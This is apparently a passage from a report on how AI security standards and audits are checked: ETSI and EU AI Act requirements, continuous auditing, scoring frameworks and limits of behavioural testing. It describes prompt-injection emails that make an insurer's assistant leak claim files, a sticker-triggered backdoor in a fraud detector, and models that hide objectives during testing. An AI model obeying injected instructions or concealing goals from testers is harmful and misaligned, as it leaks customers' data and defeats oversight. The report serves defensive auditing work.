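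Ease of checking was only one reason for choosing these three. The UK government's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* calls them the most important requirements, and its earlier *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things security* mentions the burden on manufacturers. SecurityWeek reported that they were attractive because they were easy to implement and enforce and would protect consumers from many of the most significant risks, such as Mirai, which took over devices that still had their default passwords. Officials also considered making retailers sell only products labelled as meeting all 13 guidelines, but this was not the preferred option in the *Secure by Design Consultation Stage Regulatory Impact Assessment* from DCMS, the culture department, which was then in charge of the policy.

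The law also made the guideline on disclosure easier to follow. Under the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations*, the manufacturer must say when a person who reports a problem will get an acknowledgement and status updates. The manufacturer must provide this information free, in English, and without requiring personal data. Barrera and colleagues had found only the password guideline actionable, but a company could quickly work through these disclosure requirements.

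Manufacturers show compliance by writing their own statement, as the British standards body BSI (2024) explains (not the German agency with the same initials), so no outside laboratory has to be involved. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules. Manufacturers still found compliance "more complex, uncertain and costly than anticipated", according to the UK government's survey *Cyber security of consumer IoT*. For example, many didn't know whether the law covered products that connect only through Bluetooth.

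A similar selection from EN 304 223 might include publishing a disclosure policy and releasing hashes of model files. Both are easy to check, but neither would stop the email with hidden instructions. The device law, by contrast, had one simple, checkable rule that happened to block a very common attack.

### The AI standard's missing tests

TS 104 216 is meant to set out how to assess conformance with EN 304 223, as TS 103 701 did for the devices standard. WiredGov described it as "currently in development" in January 2026.

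A test for AI systems could work like the device tests. For the provision on limiting permissions, the insurer could list everything its email assistant may do and give a reason for each permission. A tester would then log in as the assistant and try to open a file that isn't on the list. This test has a clear result, but a test of the requirement to "withstand attacks" won't have one until someone sets a pass mark.

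### Article 15 and its late standard

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against threats such as data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which is about as hard to check as ETSI's "proportionate".

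The insurer's fraud detector is probably not a high-risk system, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not detecting fraudulent car claims. The list does include tools that screen job applicants.

A *harmonised standard* is supposed to supply the detail. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The cybersecurity standard for Article 15, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. It is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately achieves a security objective. EN 304 223 lacks such criteria, so the draft could be a big improvement if its criteria turn out to be specific.

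The standard is also late. Its catalogue entry lists the draft as due to go to national bodies for comment on 27 August 2025, but it went out on 7 May 2026. Publication is listed for 12 January 2027, which looks optimistic given that date. The Act originally applied the high-risk rules to systems such as applicant screening from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards weren't ready. Under the proposal, the rules would apply at the latest from 2 December 2027 for these systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

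Finishing a standard won't necessarily lead to independent checks either, because the Act lets providers of most listed high-risk systems, including those that screen applicants, assess their own conformity.

### Continuous auditing, step by step

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), or TS 104 008, covers changes between annual audits by having software repeat the checks on a schedule and whenever the system changes. An organisation can apply this method to requirements from any law, standard or company policy, not just those about security. ETSI (2026) presents it as support for the AI Act's duty to monitor systems after sale, but the Act doesn't require this method.

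There are six steps, A0 to A5. The last column applies them to the insurer's email assistant, with invented figures:

| Step | What happens | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A0: scoping | The organisation collects the requirements that apply | One customer's data must not reach another person |
| A1: operationalisation | It turns them into risks, metrics, thresholds and measurements | At most 0.1% of malicious test emails may extract a claim file |
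| A2: measurement | Software gathers evidence automatically | A test copy receives 1,000 malicious emails every week and after each update |
| A3: analysis | Software compares the results with the thresholds | Four emails succeed, or 0.4% |
| A4: reporting | The report and conformity status are updated | The status changes to non-conformant |
| A5: follow-up | The organisation corrects the fault and the next cycle checks the correction | The insurer narrows the assistant's access and runs the test again |

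A supplier can also share its results through a software interface. The insurer's system could then check the current status of the software company's component instead of relying on last year's certificate. ETSI describes a "living certificate", which a certification body could renew or revoke automatically as new evidence arrives.

Most of the difficult decisions are in step A1, where the organisation under audit chooses the metrics and thresholds. If it accepts a risk, the assessment leaves that risk out. The insurer could accept the risk of malicious emails, measure something easier, and report that its assistant conforms.

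ETSI partly protects against this by requiring the organisation to justify each threshold by the system's intended use and context, and by having stakeholders review the plan before the checks begin. An outside auditor, if there is one, verifies or formally accepts the scope and metrics. But in a self-assessment the organisation is its own auditor, so the outcome depends a lot on how demanding the stakeholders are.

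ETSI's worked example shows how much a threshold can change a requirement. A fictional company has an assistant that summarises support tickets, and *no* readable personal data may appear in the assistant's answers or logs. The company's engineers set the limit at 0.5% of outputs and log entries, because scanners raise false alarms and zero is often impractical. A month's scan finds 0.3%, so the report marks the system "conformant".

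If the assistant produced 20,000 outputs and log entries that month, the scanner would have found personal data in 60 of them. If it found only half of the real cases, the true rate would be 0.6%, which is over the limit. ETSI requires organisations to identify such sources of uncertainty, but the example report gives only the 0.3% figure.

Still, a written limit of 0.5% is better than "proportionate protections" because a customer can object to it and compare it with a competitor's.

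### Turning evidence into fixed scores

Two auditors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) try to prevent this by using fixed rules to calculate the conclusion from the evidence.

An assessor first looks at specified files, such as a project's configuration and security policy, and scores each control from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). The framework links these controls to the mitigations in MITRE ATLAS. Some controls are mandatory for a mitigation and others can substitute for each other, so the strength of mitigation *m* is

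μ(m) = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest substitute control)

Software then rates how feasible each attack technique is, again from 0 to 3. If any core mitigation for a technique scores 0, the technique is rated 3, the worst rating. For example, if the core mitigations against stealing a model through queries are access control, which scores 2, and a query limit, which scores 0, the technique is rated 3. A weak query limit, scoring 1, would lower the rating to 2. The rating falls to 0 only if both core mitigations score 3 and the optional ones, such as monitoring, score at least 2.

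Huang and colleagues proved that the rules always produce a rating and that strengthening a control never makes a rating worse. An automated solver ran 302 checks and found no counterexample. These properties of the arithmetic are useful in an audit tool, but they don't show that attacks rated 0 fail more often in practice.

People still assign the scores. When two assessors independently scored 15 controls for each of two open-source projects, they agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores (60%), and all but one of the rest were one level apart. Huang and colleagues think such small differences are unlikely to dominate the results. But in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't, and a 0 on a core mitigation triggers the worst rating. The assessors disagreed on whether one project had any vulnerability scanning (one gave a 0 and the other a 2). In such cases,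 they reviewed the evidence together and kept the lower score if it was still ambiguous.

Public repositories also had suitable evidence for only a fixed subset of 15 of the framework's 62 controls, and a filter against prompt injection wasn't one of them. The evidence for access control was the project's readme, security policy and other documentation, so the score partly measures how well a project describes itself.

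The results also depend on the choice of rules. Under a stricter version in which no control could substitute for another, all five projects in the study got the worst rating for all 54 techniques, and strengthening eight controls made no difference. Under the normal rules, the same improvements reduced the total score by 7% to 18%, though every project still had at least one technique at the worst rating. Once people have agreed on the rules and the scores, fixed rules make an assessment repeatable, which helps a customer who disputes the result point to the exact score or rule behind it.

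### Rules an agent's software can enforce

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that accompanies an AI agent and states what the agent may do. Each rule specifies who is acting, the action, what it affects, the conditions, and whether to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. For the insurer, a rule could forbid the assistant to send a claim file to anyone but the claimant. The card also lists exceptions, each with an approver and an expiry period, the events to log, and links to frameworks such as NIST's and the EU AI Act.

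A program checks only that each card is complete and consistent. For example, it rejects a card that expires before it starts, or one under which logs would be deleted before their review is due. A card that allowed the assistant to send any file to anyone could still pass. To do so, it would have to include at least one reference for each category of assurance framework, so those references are weak evidence of compliance.

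How the card is enforced matters even more. Mavračić describes it both as guidance that an agent reads and as input for enforcement software. As with the harness rules described earlier, a malicious email can override the card unless ordinary software enforces it. A tester can confirm that this enforcement works by trying to break it.

### What tests of behaviour can't verify

All these methods work best when the property being checked leaves visible evidence. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that some of the most important properties do not leave such evidence, including hidden objectives and a tendency to deceive. A model that conceals a hidden objective during testing produces the same test record as a model without one.

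The insurer's detector with the sticker backdoor has a similar problem. It handles every ordinary photograph correctly, and a tester who doesn't know about the sticker will probably never include it in a test. Either a clean model or a poisoned one could get a perfect score on 10,000 photographs.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests work for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a certain capability or stays within a stated limit on bias. They object to treating tests as proof that something is absent. They reviewed 21 governance instruments and compared the access each instrument's evidence seems to assume with the access independent testers usually get. In each of their seven main cases, testers lacked enough access for at least one claim.

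The logic is sound, but it is strongest when concealment is perfect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would pass the tests 60% of the time, while a clean model always passes. After a pass, the chance falls to about 6%:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) ≈ 0.06

That is useful evidence, but far from verification. The chance would stay at 10% if the model with the hidden objective always passed, and nobody knows the true value of the 60% figure.

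The survey of governance instruments is less convincing. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text, and they acknowledge that their coding is partly a judgement about what testers should be able to obtain. A law can require a company to assess a catastrophic risk without requiring proof that the risk is absent.

They propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that looks for a property in the model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The other two methods are disabling parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and comparing the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat all three tests in a secure computing environment and publish the result even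 if unfavourable.

This could catch things that ordinary tests miss, but it has a similar weakness. A probe that finds nothing may have been designed to detect the wrong pattern. Seth and Sankarapu call this kind of objection the strongest to their proposal, and reply that three independent methods are harder to fool than one. Their trial would also leave out the claims that motivate the paper, such as the general claim that a model has no hidden objective. It covers statements of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as that the model refuses to help with biological weapons. They also say the full set of methods isn't yet practical for the largest models.

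The argument is a good reason for security guidance to set requirements on what a system *can* do. An auditor can verify that the email assistant has no access to other customers' files while it reads a stranger's email, even though the auditor can't verify that it will never obey a stranger. Checking access requires no knowledge of the model's intentions.

### Do certified organisations suffer less harm?

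A check can accurately confirm that a measure is in place even if the measure isn't useful. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is a good place to look for evidence because it is simple and has run since 2014. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection against malware. Organisations fill in a questionnaire that a certification body reviews, and the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests.

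The British government says organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. This figure compares organisations that chose to adopt the controls with those that didn't. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year per 1,000 firms and careless firms make ten, whether or not they are certified. If all the careful firms get certified and none of the careless ones do, certified firms will make 90% fewer claims even though certification has no effect. The two groups may also differ in size and in the insurance they hold, since small organisations can get cover included with their certificate.

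The scheme probably has some effect. In *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), Such and colleagues assessed the five controls against a sample of vulnerabilities in the networks of small and medium-sized firms, and found that the controls fully or partly mitigated nearly all of them. This method avoids the bias that arises when more careful firms are the ones that choose certification. But the vulnerabilities were ones that attackers can exploit over the internet with widely available tools, which the scheme was designed to stop. The government's 2024 impact evaluation relied heavily on the views of certified organisations. Most of them were confident in the controls, but they couldn't know how many attacks they would have suffered without them.

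In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues examined what can still go wrong in an organisation that complies perfectly with a security standard. They went through three American standards, for federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid, assuming that an organisation followed each one literally as a checklist, and found 148 security problems of varying severity. Experts at organisations that used the standards assessed 49 of these problems, confirmed that 36 existed in their own organisations, and said that another ten could plausibly occur elsewhere.

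So full compliance can leave serious gaps. The study doesn't show that compliance is useless, because it didn't compare compliant organisations with others, and the experts reviewed only a third of the problems. It does suggest that standards could be improved cheaply by having people look for these problems before anyone relies on them. Stevens and colleagues also found no clear process for reporting flaws in standards, although one often exists for flaws in software.

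### The evidence on AI guidance

There seems to be no comparable evidence for AI guidance yet. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 only in December 2025, and no published study appears to compare attacks on organisations that do and don't follow it.

Even adoption is hard to measure. In a DSIT survey published in 2024, nearly half of the businesses that used or planned to use AI had no security practices specifically for it, and another 13% weren't sure. The survey predates the UK Code, so it provides a useful baseline but can't show whether the Code has worked. A later survey would have to ask about particular measures, because a company can say it follows a voluntary code without having changed anything.

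The best evidence so far concerns single safeguards. The test proposed earlier, which sends the same malicious emails to two versions of an assistant, could show that narrower permissions help against those emails. It could not show whether an insurer that meets all 49 of ETSI's requirements will suffer fewer breaches than one that meets ten of them well.
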